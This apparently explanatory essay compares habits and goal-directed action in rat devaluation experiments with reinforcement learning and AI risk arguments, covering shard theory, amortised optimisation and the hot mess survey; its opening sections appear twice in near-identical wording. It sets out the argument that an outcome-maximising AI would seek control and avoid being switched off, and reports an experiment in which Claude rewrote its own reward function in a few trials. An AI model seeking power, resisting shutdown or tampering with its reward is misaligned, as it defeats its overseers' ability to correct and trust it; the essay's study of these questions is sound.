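# Habitual and goal-directed control in animals and humans as an analogy for AI

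## What habits and goal-directed actions are, and why the AI debate refers to them

Habits and goal-directed actions are two kinds of learned behaviour that psychologists distinguish in animals and people. A habit is an action that a situation triggers because the agent has often performed it or been rewarded for it there, regardless of how much the agent now values the outcome. A goal-directed action is one that the agent chooses because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it currently wants. For example, someone who has just moved house can work out a new route home from the office, which is goal-directed, but may still turn towards her old address out of habit while talking to a friend.

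The distinction between habits and goal-directed actions comes largely from laboratory work on rats, and writers have since used it in arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). People learn much of what they do through reward and repetition, and so, roughly, do many AI systems. Some writers conclude that AI systems will only ever act from habit. Others reply that people learn in much the same way and still make plans and carry them out.

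### The devaluation experiment

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be acting purposefully or out of habit, and the behavior looks the same either way. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used a test that can distinguish the two, and variants of it have been the standard ever since. Each rat received sugar pellets and grain pellets, one earned by pressing the lever and the other delivered free. Once the rats had learned to press, the experimenters removed the lever and made one food repellent by letting each rat eat it and then making the rat ill, until it refused that food. This was the earned food in the experimental group and the free food in the control group. The experimenters then returned the lever and counted presses without delivering any food.

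The experiment included a control group because illness might make a rat press less for reasons unrelated to the lever. Rats in both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food from their training, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed only in whether the rats had earned that food by pressing the lever.

Withholding food during the test matters just as much, because the rat then has only its earlier learning to rely on. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat that didn't know what pressing led to could learn during the test that it now led to something unpleasant. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) point out in their review, *Hierarchical Action Control*, that even rats with very long training quickly stop pressing when the lever still delivers pellets.

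Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice, once giving the two foods on separate days and once alternating them strictly within each session. Both times, the rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control rats did. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it found repellent. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that the lever brings this pellet and that this pellet is no longer worth having.

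Adams reported in 1982 that the effect disappears after enough training. Rats with long practice went on pressing for food that they would no longer eat. Drummond and Niv illustrate the contrast in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* by comparing four daily sessions with fifteen. According to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, several laboratories have reproduced Adams's finding, but a 2010 study found rats still sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions. It is also disputed whether long practice does the same to people in the laboratory. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce the effect and failed each time.

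The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of practice. Before 1981, several experimenters had looked for an effect of devaluation in rats that pressed levers freely, and none had found one. Perez and Dickinson attribute these failures to the type of schedule. The earlier studies had used interval schedules, on which food becomes available again only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing food, so pressing twice as fast produces twice as much. In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues compared the two schedules directly. When they matched the groups so that a press was equally likely to produce food on either schedule, devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio group. The result was the same when they instead matched the groups on how often food arrived.

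Dickinson concluded in 1985 that behaviour stays goal-directed because the animal keeps experiencing a link between how much it presses a lever and how much food it gets, and that repetition alone does not explain habits. An interval schedule hides that link because pressing faster soon stops bringing more food. Long training hides it too, because a well-practised rat presses at a steady rate and so never finds out what a different rate would bring. The same behaviour can therefore be a goal-directed action in one animal and a habit in another, and an observer cannot tell which just by watching it.

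### Two conditions for goal-directed action

Dickinson and his colleagues call an action goal-directed if the agent knows that the action causes the outcome and wants the outcome when it acts. Perez and Dickinson describe this as an interaction between a belief and a desire. These terms have a modest meaning in the rat experiments. A rat has the desire if its lever pressing changes when the food loses its value, and it has the belief if its pressing changes when the lever no longer affects whether food comes.

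Devaluation is the test for desire, although a rat that passes it must also have linked the lever to the food. To test the belief on its own, experimenters use contingency degradation, which breaks the causal connection between pressing and food but leaves the food as attractive as ever. If they simply handed out free food as often as pressing earned it, a rat busy eating free pellets would have less time to press, and its pressing would drop whatever it believed. In 1998 Balleine and Dickinson avoided this problem by using two foods. Their rats pressed for one of them, with a 1 in 20 chance of a pellet per press. The experimenters then began to deliver free food as well, with the same 1 in 20 chance in every second without a press. For some rats the free food was the kind they were pressing for, so pressing no longer gained them anything over waiting. For the rest it was the other food,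 so pressing was still the only way to get the food it had always earned. The second group pressed more, though both groups had free food to eat.

It is harder to interpret a rat that fails such tests. Researchers usually count its behaviour as habit, so they infer habit from finding no difference between two groups. Balleine and Dezfouli object that a confused or forgetful animal would produce the same result, as would one that knows what the lever does and what the food is worth but has trouble combining the two. Watson, O’Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out that animal studies often have few subjects, so a real difference can go unnoticed. They also note that all rats slow down during a test without food, which shrinks the gap between the groups, so an experimenter who counts presses over a longer period is more likely to find "habit".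 Researchers even disagree about whether insensitivity to reward is inherent to habits. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, set out the alternative, that it depends on how much control the agent exerts over a habit it already has.

I think a drop in pressing is good evidence of goal-directed control, but a steady rate is much weaker evidence of habit.

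## What habits and goal-directed actions are, and why the AI debate refers to them

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of learned behaviour in animals and people, habits and goal-directed actions. A habit is an action that a situation triggers because the agent has often performed it or earned a reward by it there, regardless of how much the agent now values the outcome. A goal-directed action is one that the agent chooses because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it currently wants. Someone who has just moved house can work out a new way home from the office, which is goal-directed, but may still turn towards her old address out of habit while talking to a friend.

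The distinction between habits and goal-directed actions comes largely from laboratory work on rats, and writers now use it in arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). People learn much of what they do through reward and repetition, and so, in a rough sense, do many AI systems. Some writers conclude that AI systems will only ever have habits. Others reply that people learn in much the same way and still make plans and carry them out.

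### The devaluation experiment

A hungry rat pressing a lever for food looks the same whether it acts purposefully or out of habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used a test that can distinguish the two, and researchers still use variants of it. They gave each rat sugar pellets and grain pellets, one earned by pressing the lever and the other delivered for free. Once the rats had learned to press, the experimenters removed the lever, let them eat one of the foods, and then made them ill, until they refused that food. In the experimental group this was the food that pressing had earned, and in the control group it was the free food. The experimenters then returned the lever and counted presses without delivering any food.

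Illness might make a rat press less for reasons unrelated to the lever, so the experiment included a control group. Rats in both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food from their training, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed only in whether the rats had earned that food by pressing the lever.

Withholding food during the test is just as important, because it leaves the rat with only its earlier learning to rely on. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat that did not know what pressing led to could learn during the test that it now led to something unpleasant. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) note in their review, *Hierarchical Action Control*, that even rats with very long training quickly stop pressing when it still delivers pellets.

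Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice, once with the two foods on separate days and once with the foods strictly alternating within each session. Both times, the rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control rats. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it already disliked. To press less, a rat had to learn on one occasion that the lever brings this pellet, learn on another that the pellet is no longer worth having, and combine the two.

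Adams reported in 1982 that the devaluation effect disappears after enough training. Rats with long practice went on pressing a lever for food that they would no longer eat. Drummond and Niv's *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* illustrates the contrast by comparing four daily sessions with fifteen. According to Perez and Dickinson's *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (2019), several laboratories have reproduced Adams's finding, but a 2010 study found rats still sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions. Whether long practice makes people in the laboratory insensitive to devaluation is also in dispute. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce this insensitivity, all of which failed.

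The effect of devaluation depends on the reward schedule as well as on practice. Before 1981, several experimenters had looked for an effect of devaluation in rats that pressed levers freely, and none had found one. Perez and Dickinson point to the schedules these studies used. The earlier studies had used interval schedules, on which food becomes available again only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing food, so pressing twice as fast produces twice as much. In 1983, Dickinson and his colleagues compared the schedules directly. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio group, whether they matched the groups on how likely a press was to produce food or on how often food arrived.

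Dickinson concluded in 1985 that an animal's behaviour stays goal-directed as long as the animal keeps experiencing a link between how much it presses and how much food it gets, and that repetition alone does not explain habits. An interval schedule hides that link because pressing faster soon stops earning more food. Long training hides it too, because a well-practised rat presses at a steady rate and so never finds out what a different rate would bring. The same activity can therefore be a goal-directed action in one animal and a habit in another, and an observer cannot tell which by watching the animal press the lever.

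### Two conditions for goal-directed action

Dickinson and his colleagues define an action as goal-directed if the agent knows that the action causes the outcome and wants the outcome when it acts. Perez and Dickinson describe this as an interaction between a belief and a desire. The rat experiments use these terms in a modest sense. A rat has the relevant desire if its lever pressing changes when the food loses its value, and the relevant belief if its pressing changes when the lever no longer affects whether food comes.

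Devaluation tests for desire, although a rat that passes must also have linked the lever to the food. To test that belief separately, experimenters use a procedure called contingency degradation, in which they keep the food as attractive as before but break the causal link between pressing and getting it. If they just give out free food as often as pressing earns it, a rat may press less whatever it believes, because eating the free pellets leaves it less time to press. Balleine and Dickinson avoided this problem in an experiment reported in 1998 by using two foods. Their rats pressed for one of the foods, and each press had a 1 in 20 chance of earning a pellet. The experimenters then began to deliver free food as well, with a 1 in 20 chance in each second that the rat did not press. For some rats, the free food was the kind they were working for, so pressing no longer gained them anything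 over waiting. Other rats got the other kind free, so they still had to press to get the food they were working for. These rats pressed more than the first group, though both groups had free food to eat.

A rat that fails such tests is harder to interpret. Researchers usually classify its behaviour as habit, which means that they infer habit from finding no difference between two groups. Balleine and Dezfouli object that a confused or forgetful animal would produce the same result, as would one that knows what the lever does and what the food is worth but has trouble combining the two. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, adds that animal studies often have too few subjects to detect a real difference. All rats also slow down during a test without food, so the gap between the groups tends to shrink, and an experimenter who counts presses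 over a longer period is more likely to find "habit". Researchers also disagree about whether insensitivity to reward is part of the nature of habits. *Motivational control of habits*, by Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), sets out the alternative that it depends on whether the agent has enough reason to restrain the habit.

In a devaluation test, a drop in pressing is therefore a good sign of goal-directed control, but a steady rate is a much weaker sign of habit. A similar test of an AI system would have the same problem. If the system kept taking a pointless action, it might be acting out of habit, or it might not have understood that the action had become pointless.

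### Cached values and planned values

Psychologists disagreed about what rats learn long before anyone ran these tests. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a connection between a situation and a response, and that the animal keeps no record of the reward itself. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what leads to what, forming something like a map. Two families of algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, make these ideas precise.

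Model-free learning is learning how good actions are from past rewards, without a representation of what each action leads to. The learner keeps one number for each action in each situation, which researchers call a cached value, and it changes that number only through further experience of the action. Take a rat whose every press earns a pellet, and let the pellet be worth 1. After each press the learner compares the reward *r* with its stored estimate *Q* and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way:

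new *Q* = old *Q* + 0.1 × (*r* − old *Q*)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the gap between what came and what the learner expected. Starting from 0, the estimate is 0.1 after one press and 0.19 after two. Each press removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so after *n* rewarded presses the estimate is

*Q* = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

which comes to about 0.96 after 30 presses. Now the experimenters take the lever away, and the pellets make the rat ill. The rat makes no presses during this time, so there is no prediction error for pressing, and the cached value stays at 0.96.

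Model-based planning is choosing an action by predicting its consequences with a learned model of the world. Here the learner stores the probability that a press brings food and, separately, what the food is worth, and it multiplies them when it has to choose:

planned value = P(food given press) × present worth of the food

The planned value is 1 × 1 = 1 before the illness and drops to 1 × 0 = 0 immediately afterwards, without another press. A modeller can also treat poisoned food as worse than nothing. The simulation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* sets the food's worth at −1, so the planned value falls to −1.

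| Rewarded presses in training | Cached value before illness | Cached value after illness | Planned value before illness | Planned value after illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

A purely model-free learner cannot behave like the moderately trained rats. When the lever comes back, the experimental and control rats have made comparable numbers of presses and received comparable rewards. A model-free learner relies only on this history, so its cached value for pressing is the same in both groups, and both should press equally often. Less training or a slower learning rate would lower the cached value equally in both groups. During the test, the value also falls by a tenth with every unrewarded press, again at the same pace in both. The difference that Adams and Dickinson found therefore requires something in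 the rat that connects the lever with one particular food.

A pure planner has the opposite problem. Once the food is devalued, the planner's value for pressing drops to 0 whether it has pressed 10 times or 300, but Adams's rats kept pressing after long training. Many researchers therefore suppose that the brain uses both habit and planning, and they call the process that decides how much each controls a given choice arbitration.

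The difference is greater in real tasks, which have more steps than a single press. The value that a model-free learner stores for a choice covers all the reward it can expect from that point on. To update it, the learner adds the immediate reward to the stored value of the next situation and compares the sum with its old estimate. A driver's stored value for turning left at a junction therefore combines every later stretch of the way home. If she hears on the radio that a road further on is shut, she can't subtract that stretch because, as Drummond and Niv explain, a model-free learner doesn't store the value of each part separately. She would have to drive into the closure, perhaps several times, to learn to avoid it. A driver with a map can mark the road as closed and work out a new route.

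Planning takes time and effort because it means searching through sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows quickly with every step ahead. Looking up a stored value takes little of either. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe the choice between the two as a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility. If the world stays the same, a model-free learner with enough experience chooses as well as a planner. Habits can also be finely tuned to circumstances, as when someone walks home without thinking and still turns left at the right corner.

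Researchers disagree about whether a cached value is the right model of a habit. Watson and colleagues report an argument by Miller and others that a learner with cached values still chooses by value, and that a true habit comes from repetition alone, regardless of reward. On that view, model-free and model-based computations both serve goal-directed choice. The disagreement affects which experiments count as evidence of habit, but not the table above, because a response strengthened by repetition is as insensitive to the poisoning of a pellet as a cached value is.

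### The heuristic-policy claim

Most prominent AI systems come out of deep learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the numerical connections in a large artificial neural network, step by step, until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, and researchers can read them off the finished network only in part. That leaves room for dispute about what kind of thing training produces. The heuristic-policy claim is the claim that deep learning produces collections of learned rules of thumb, or heuristics, and does not produce systems that search for actions maximising an outcome. (A policy, in reinforcement learning, is a mapping from situations to actions.)

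The claim is an objection to one argument for expecting AI catastrophe. That argument begins with a system that predicts where each available action would lead and takes the one that scores highest on some outcome. In the argument, this outcome differs slightly from the one the developers intended. A system can do better on almost any outcome if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A capable enough system of this kind would therefore try to gain control, even though no one trained it to, because its search would identify control as useful.

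Every later step in the argument depends on the network searching for strategies. If the heuristic-policy claim is right, a network holds only rules that worked in training and does not search for strategies that were never rewarded, so the later steps do not follow. Such a network could still be dangerous, because its rules can fail badly in unfamiliar situations and people can misuse it. It could also be very skilled, since a large enough collection of rules might cover most of what a profession does.

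A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it will not eat is a natural analogy for an AI system that acts from habit, and a sick rat that stops pressing is a natural analogy for one that pursues goals. Both analogies need care, because Dickinson's two conditions for goal-directed action are much weaker than what the catastrophe argument requires. The rat that stops pressing meets both conditions, but it has not compared all its possible actions and picked the best, and it wants pellets only while it is hungry. An AI system could likewise pass a devaluation test without maximising anything.

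A rule of thumb need not be a habit. "Avoid moves that lose the queen for nothing" is a heuristic, but a chess player has to look ahead to follow it. According to Drummond and Niv, expert players mix habitual and goal-directed control within one game. In the middle game they rarely plan many moves ahead and rely on what they have learned about good positions, such as the advantage of holding the centre. Near the end they work through all the relevant replies. A trained network might combine learned judgement and search in a similar way, in which case neither "bundle of heuristics" nor "outcome-maximiser" would describe it well.

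### A lifetime of learning, or evolution

People who compare AI training with the human case may mean either of two comparisons, and they do not always say which. One is with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and over millions of years this produced brains. These brains do not aim to spread genes. People want food, company and sex, and many use contraception. Writers who draw this comparison liken the training score to reproductive success and the finished network to a human being. They use it mostly to argue that a system can end up with goals other than the criterion that shaped it.

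The lifetime comparison likens AI training to the learning of one brain between birth and adulthood. The training score then corresponds to the brain's own reward signal, and the network's connections correspond to the connections between nerve cells that experience has altered. This has some biological support. Drummond and Niv describe evidence that the chemical messenger dopamine carries reward prediction errors to the brain circuit for habits. These errors act much like the bracketed term in the formula above, which drives a model-free learner. The lifetime comparison bears on the question the lever experiments address, how a system that learns from reward divides its behaviour between habit and planning, and it is the main subject of what follows.

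A rat learns about a lever within a few sessions, but evolution has already equipped its brain to learn what leads to what. The 1981 result shows a rat planning after a short course of reward. It does not show whether reward could build the ability to plan in a learner that starts without it, as an artificial network does.

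## The case that human minds show learned systems stay heuristic

People are the most capable learners anyone has been able to study, and they often act without searching for the best available action. Those who expect AI systems to stay heuristic take this as their best evidence. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the AI researcher Quintin Pope, asks whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The arguments for the mishmash vary considerably in strength, and the most general one concerns the time and effort that thinking takes.

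### Computing an answer or having one ready

Beren Millidge set out the argument in 2022 in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which he wrote while working at the AI company Conjecture. Direct optimisation means computing the best answer to a problem when the system meets it. A chess program does this when, for every move, it builds a new tree of possible moves and replies and picks the most promising branch. An amortised policy is a mapping from situations to answers, learned through computationally intensive optimisation during training. The term comes from statistics and draws on the accounting idea of spreading a large expense over many uses.

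Millidge's own formulas concern a statistical problem, and a reader of the post found errors in them and proposed a simpler version, which the following adapts. Let *x* be the problem, *y* a possible answer, *A* the set of answers the system can consider, and *L*(*x*, *y*) a loss, a number that is lower for better answers. Direct optimisation is then

*y*\* = the *y* in *A* that makes *L*(*x*, *y*) smallest

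All the work happens after *x* arrives. An amortised policy needs two steps. The developers first collect problems *xᵢ* with good solutions *yᵢ*, and adjust the connections φ of a network *f* until its answers match those solutions as closely as possible:

φ\* = the φ that makes the average mismatch between *f*(*xᵢ*; φ) and *yᵢ* smallest

From then on, the answer to a new problem is *f*(*x*; φ\*), with no search over *y*. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the solutions, so the algorithms use substitutes, such as the prediction errors that update a cached value.

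Suppose a game offers 30 moves in every position. Looking four moves ahead means examining 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, and looking six ahead means examining 729 million. A trained network does the same amount of computation for every position, however hard. If training takes as much computation as a million searches, and each use of the network takes a thousandth as much as a search, the network saves computation overall after about 1,001,000 uses.

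Developers of language models face the same choice. They often have a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a piece of text. They can have the language model write a hundred answers and return the one with the highest predicted rating. This requires no further training, but the language model has to write a hundred answers every time. Or they can train the language model on the ratings until its first answer tends to score well.

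The two methods differ most on problems unlike any the system has met. A direct optimiser with enough computing power can act in ways unrelated to its past behaviour. An amortised policy can only extend what it learned, and Millidge thinks current networks almost certainly cannot do this accurately far outside their training data. Even with unlimited computing power, an amortised policy would reach only the best estimate, based on its dataset, of what a solution looks like, while a direct optimiser would find the best solution. Millidge imagines asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training text contains speculation about what such a book would say but not the book itself, so a perfectly trained model would produce more speculation.

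Millidge infers that amortised systems are "likely much safer overall". Their behaviour should stay close to what they did before, and developers can influence it through the choice of data as well as through the reward.

According to Millidge, the human mix of model-free learning and model-based planning is a mix of amortised and direct optimisation. People rely almost entirely on amortised responses when a task is familiar, when they are not concentrating or when they are doing several things at once. They can plan when a problem is new and hard and they have the energy. Strong game-playing programs also combine the two methods. The Go program AlphaGo searches through moves, but a learned network suggests which moves to consider and estimates how good a position is, so the search need not follow every line of play to the end. Such programs combine the methods in a fixed way, while people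 shift between them depending on the task.

Millidge expects near-term AI to be a hybrid too, relying mostly on the amortised part, though he calls himself "highly uncertain". Besides the computation planning requires, he cites the difficulty of planning in an open-ended world, where there are too many possible actions to list and much of the relevant information is hidden. Small errors in predicting one step also grow over the steps that follow, so practical planning systems usually make a new plan after each step.

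This is a good reason to expect that an amortised policy will produce most of a capable system's individual responses. It is a much weaker reason to expect that the system will not search when a lot is at stake, because people do search on problems that are new and important to them.

Millidge accepts that training may also produce a network that searches internally. In 2022 he thought this would be hard within a single pass through the network, which has a fixed number of steps and no loops. He thought it more feasible when a model can read its own earlier output, such as notes to itself. Language models now routinely write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Some readers of the post doubted that search within a single pass would be hard, since nobody knows what kind of network a search requires. Others noted that developers can build a search procedure around an amortised model.

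Another reader questioned how tightly the data limit behaviour when an AI system learns from its own trial and error. More computing power then produces more experience, so the dataset keeps growing. Unless something stops the system from exploring harmful solutions, it will eventually find some that score well, and training will build them into the policy.

An amortised policy also need not be a habit. Suppose a network is trained on thousands of episodes in which a food sometimes turns poisonous, and one of its inputs reports the poisoning. It could learn to stop pressing a lever as soon as it receives that report, without search and without ever having pressed for that poisoned food. It would then pass the test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats. So evidence that a system does not search doesn't show that it will ignore changes in an outcome's value.

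### Many values, each tied to a context

Shard theory applies a similar idea to what people want. Pope and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), developed it in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, that reward has shaped. When a friend smiles at someone, that person's reward circuits respond, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the thought of telling a joke. Over time the person acquires something like a friendship shard, which pushes them towards their friends in similar situations.

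David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, follows the process from birth. A baby starts life with reward circuits fixed by its genes and a neocortex, the brain's outer layer, whose connections are random. One day a lollipop lands on its tongue, and the sugar sets off the reward circuits. These circuits have no concept of a lollipop, so they can apply only a crude rule, such as strengthening every computation that started in the last 30 seconds. One of those computations made the baby reach for a bright red disc in the middle of its view. The next time a red lollipop appears, the baby is a little more likely to reach for it, and if the lollipop gets into its mouth, the reward strengthens the reaching again. Crying may have brought the lollipop closer, so crying is strengthened too, and the two responses join into a longer sequence. The rule also strengthens random twitches from the same half-minute,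 but twitching does not reliably lead to sugar, so it never becomes more than a tic.

At this stage a shard is a habit in the sense of the lever experiments. But many things in the baby's world occur alongside sugar, and the crude rule strengthens responses to a wide range of them. The adult ends up with a collection of values, no single one of which represents reward.

Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, gives the example of a friend called Bill. A person learns to care about Bill mostly while he is in the room, so the theory predicts that she will care about him more when she can see him. This fits the common experience of caring more about people who are present.

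In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at that moment, so the reward strengthens rules about rubbish and bins. It strengthens a desire for button presses only if such a desire was already helping to produce the behaviour. Similarly, people come to love their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Udell adds that many people know how strongly heroin would activate that system and avoid the drug for that reason, which would make no sense if they were pursuing reward.

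Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. In 2022 he reasoned that a system would not know about reward early in its training, so reward could not become its main goal. Language models, however, learn about reward from text before any reward training starts. He now thinks it more likely that a system could come to pursue reward for its own sake, but he still predicts that ordinary reward training alone will not produce this. He cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The experiment tested only for tampering, and Turner notes that nobody has good data on whether models choose ordinary actions because those actions earn reward.

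Even if Turner is right about reward, a system could be indifferent to its reward signal and still plan carefully towards something else. Shard theory allows for this. In Udell's account, a shard begins as a fixed response, but large shards acquire richer knowledge of the world and become able to plan. A student turns down a place at a prestigious law school because she expects it to make her more selfish. Udell explains this as her other values combining to keep the selfish one from growing, which requires a mind that can predict how an environment will change it and act on that prediction. If the shards bargained perfectly with one another, Udell writes, they would together behave much like a system maximising a blend of all their goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, on the other side of the dispute, uses the term "messy goal-directedness" for goal pursuit that emerges from this kind of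 mixture.

Shard theory has some biological plausibility. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, separate brain regions each handle one behaviour, such as following prey or fleeing, and send signals of varying strength to a structure called the striatum, which lets only the strongest through. Pope and Turner similarly describe shards as bidding for the plans they favour.

Shard theory also has gaps, some of which its supporters point out. Adults get better at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without new punishment. Reward circuits that follow a crude 30-second rule cannot account for this, and Udell says such puzzles might well falsify the theory. He also writes that "on priors, shard theory's attempt is probably not going to pan out".

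Critics have mainly questioned the assumption that most of the brain starts out nearly random. Twin studies show that genes influence a wide range of traits, including political attitudes, even though no gene could encode the idea of a political party. Defenders reply that genes can affect how a brain region learns without determining what it learns. This reply is consistent with the twin studies, but it makes the comparison with AI less direct, because an artificial network does not inherit a learning process tuned by evolution.

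Shard theory does not settle whether shards stay small as a learner grows. *shard theory is it true for humans*, an assessment from a cognitive science perspective, accepts the theory for very basic reward learners but leaves open whether larger systems would develop higher-level goals that control the rest. That question is close to the point in dispute. The theory's better-supported claim is that reward tends to produce several context-dependent goals instead of one.

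### Planning as a set of copied behaviours

One writer goes further than shard theory and denies that people do much long-term planning at all. On this view, what people call planning is a collection of separate behaviours picked up from others, and people do not work out distant consequences from a model of the world. The writer wrote the argument down in January 2023 and published it three years later with added notes.

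Someone thinks of a favourite cake and orders it a week ahead. On the social account, she imagines only eating the cake, whereas the usual explanation is that her brain predicts that an order placed now will bring cake next week. She has learned that people order ahead, along with a short story in which one orders food and it arrives. Someone who has never picked up the practice may love cake just as much and never think of ordering it so early. School leavers choosing a university are a plainer case, since many start looking because everyone around them is.

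The argument relies on the known difficulty of connecting a reward with an action taken long before it, as when a cake arrives a week after the decision that led to it. If the brain cannot solve this problem in general, people must get their long-range behaviour from somewhere else, and culture is the obvious source. Over many generations people copied those who succeeded, so the behaviours that survived tend to look as if they aim at something. The modern role of company founder, for example, comes with a story about pursuing a goal and routines that help to achieve it. The proponent also observes that people addicted to drugs rarely make long-term plans to get them, despite their very strong desire for them.

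Part of the case rests on introspection, as the proponent reports noticing only simple reactions to whatever is in mind, and no planning. This is weak evidence, because a brain might compare outcomes without its owner being aware of it. The rats in the devaluation experiments combined two facts about a lever and a food with nobody to copy, although their plan involved only a single lever press. People can also improve on their own. Someone alone in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would get better at the game. The proponent grants that people sometimes picture a distant outcome, such as a dream job, and work backwards from it, but holds that they build this ability out of social behaviours.

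The social account and shard theory both support this case, but they differ on where long-range plans come from. In shard theory, these plans grow out of simple responses that reward has strengthened. In the social account, they come from outside the person, and her long-term goals may have little to do with what her reward circuits favour. Both accounts could still be true of different behaviours.

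The 2026 notes concede that current language models are agentic in an important sense, since they pursue coherent goals through complicated programming tasks, break the work into parts and think of new things to try. The proponent attributes this to the models imitating human patterns of planning, with later training reinforcing the patterns that work. On this reading, nobody has found a general planning algorithm inside them.

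This makes the argument less useful as a defence of the heuristic-policy claim. If a model has learned enough planning behaviour to finish a long project, its plans will have consequences whether it copied or invented them. Their origin does matter for oversight. If planning consists of visible reasoning that a model learned from people, developers can read it and train it directly, which makes the proponent somewhat less worried. But a model that has copied people's planning may also have copied how they respond to obstacles.

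### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein considers the assumption that a very intelligent machine would pursue a single goal highly consistently. He observes that people, the most intelligent animals, contradict themselves and undermine their own plans. He also looks for evidence beyond humans, and he proposes that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be".

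He tested this by asking 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning, all with PhDs or working towards them. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, one of whom had also compiled the list of organisms, sorted all 60 by intelligence. Six others sorted them by coherence, which the instructions described in three ways: how well a single fixed goal explains what the entity does, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis, shuffled the starting order for each, and asked no one to judge both qualities.

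Sohl-Dickstein then averaged each entry's rankings. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), the more intelligent entries ranked lower for coherence. Raters also placed machine-learning models far below living creatures of the same judged intelligence. He suggests that evolution may explain this gap, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it.

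The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the trend was larger than the error bars, but he calls the study a pilot and warns that the raters may have understood the question in different ways. A person can also fit one of the study's three descriptions of coherence without fitting another. Someone with a dozen stable interests, for example, has no single fixed goal but may never work against herself. He also cautions that the ratings may depend on how well observers understand the behavior. People can easily say what a sea anemone's few behaviors are for, but they may call a crow incoherent because it does many more things and they don't understand what it is doing.

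A more serious objection is that the ratings do not measure the power to achieve outcomes. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* is mainly an attack on a later study, but it also argues that coherence as the raters understood it is unrelated to ability. Google is probably less coherent now than when it had ten employees, but it can do vastly more. People rank low for coherence but can build roads and helicopters, which sea anemones cannot. The intelligence ranking also fails to measure this ability, because raters were told to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. Neither ranking therefore measures how much a system can change the world in a direction it favours, which is what the catastrophe argument is about.

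Sohl-Dickstein anticipates part of this objection. He treats an entity's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 90 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while a less coherent system with a capability of 100 that applies 50 per cent has an effective capability of 50. His survey cannot show which of the two factors changes faster as AI systems improve. Anthropic has since replaced the survey's ratings with measurements of how models behave.

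Another reason to doubt that the trend will carry over to AI is that companies want systems that finish long tasks, and a system that keeps undermining its own work will not finish them. Training for useful agents therefore favours coherence as well as intelligence, at least in the work the companies test. Sohl-Dickstein says he would worry if intelligence and coherence started to rise together.

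## The case that human minds show learned systems come to pursue goals

People reach for biscuits out of habit, without deciding to, but they can also work out how to do jobs that nobody has taught them. Writers who expect AI systems to pursue goals base their case on this ability to work out new jobs. Most of them accept that people often act from habit. They argue that people still plan despite this, and that an AI system doing the same range of work would have to plan too.

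### A reusable engine for reasoning

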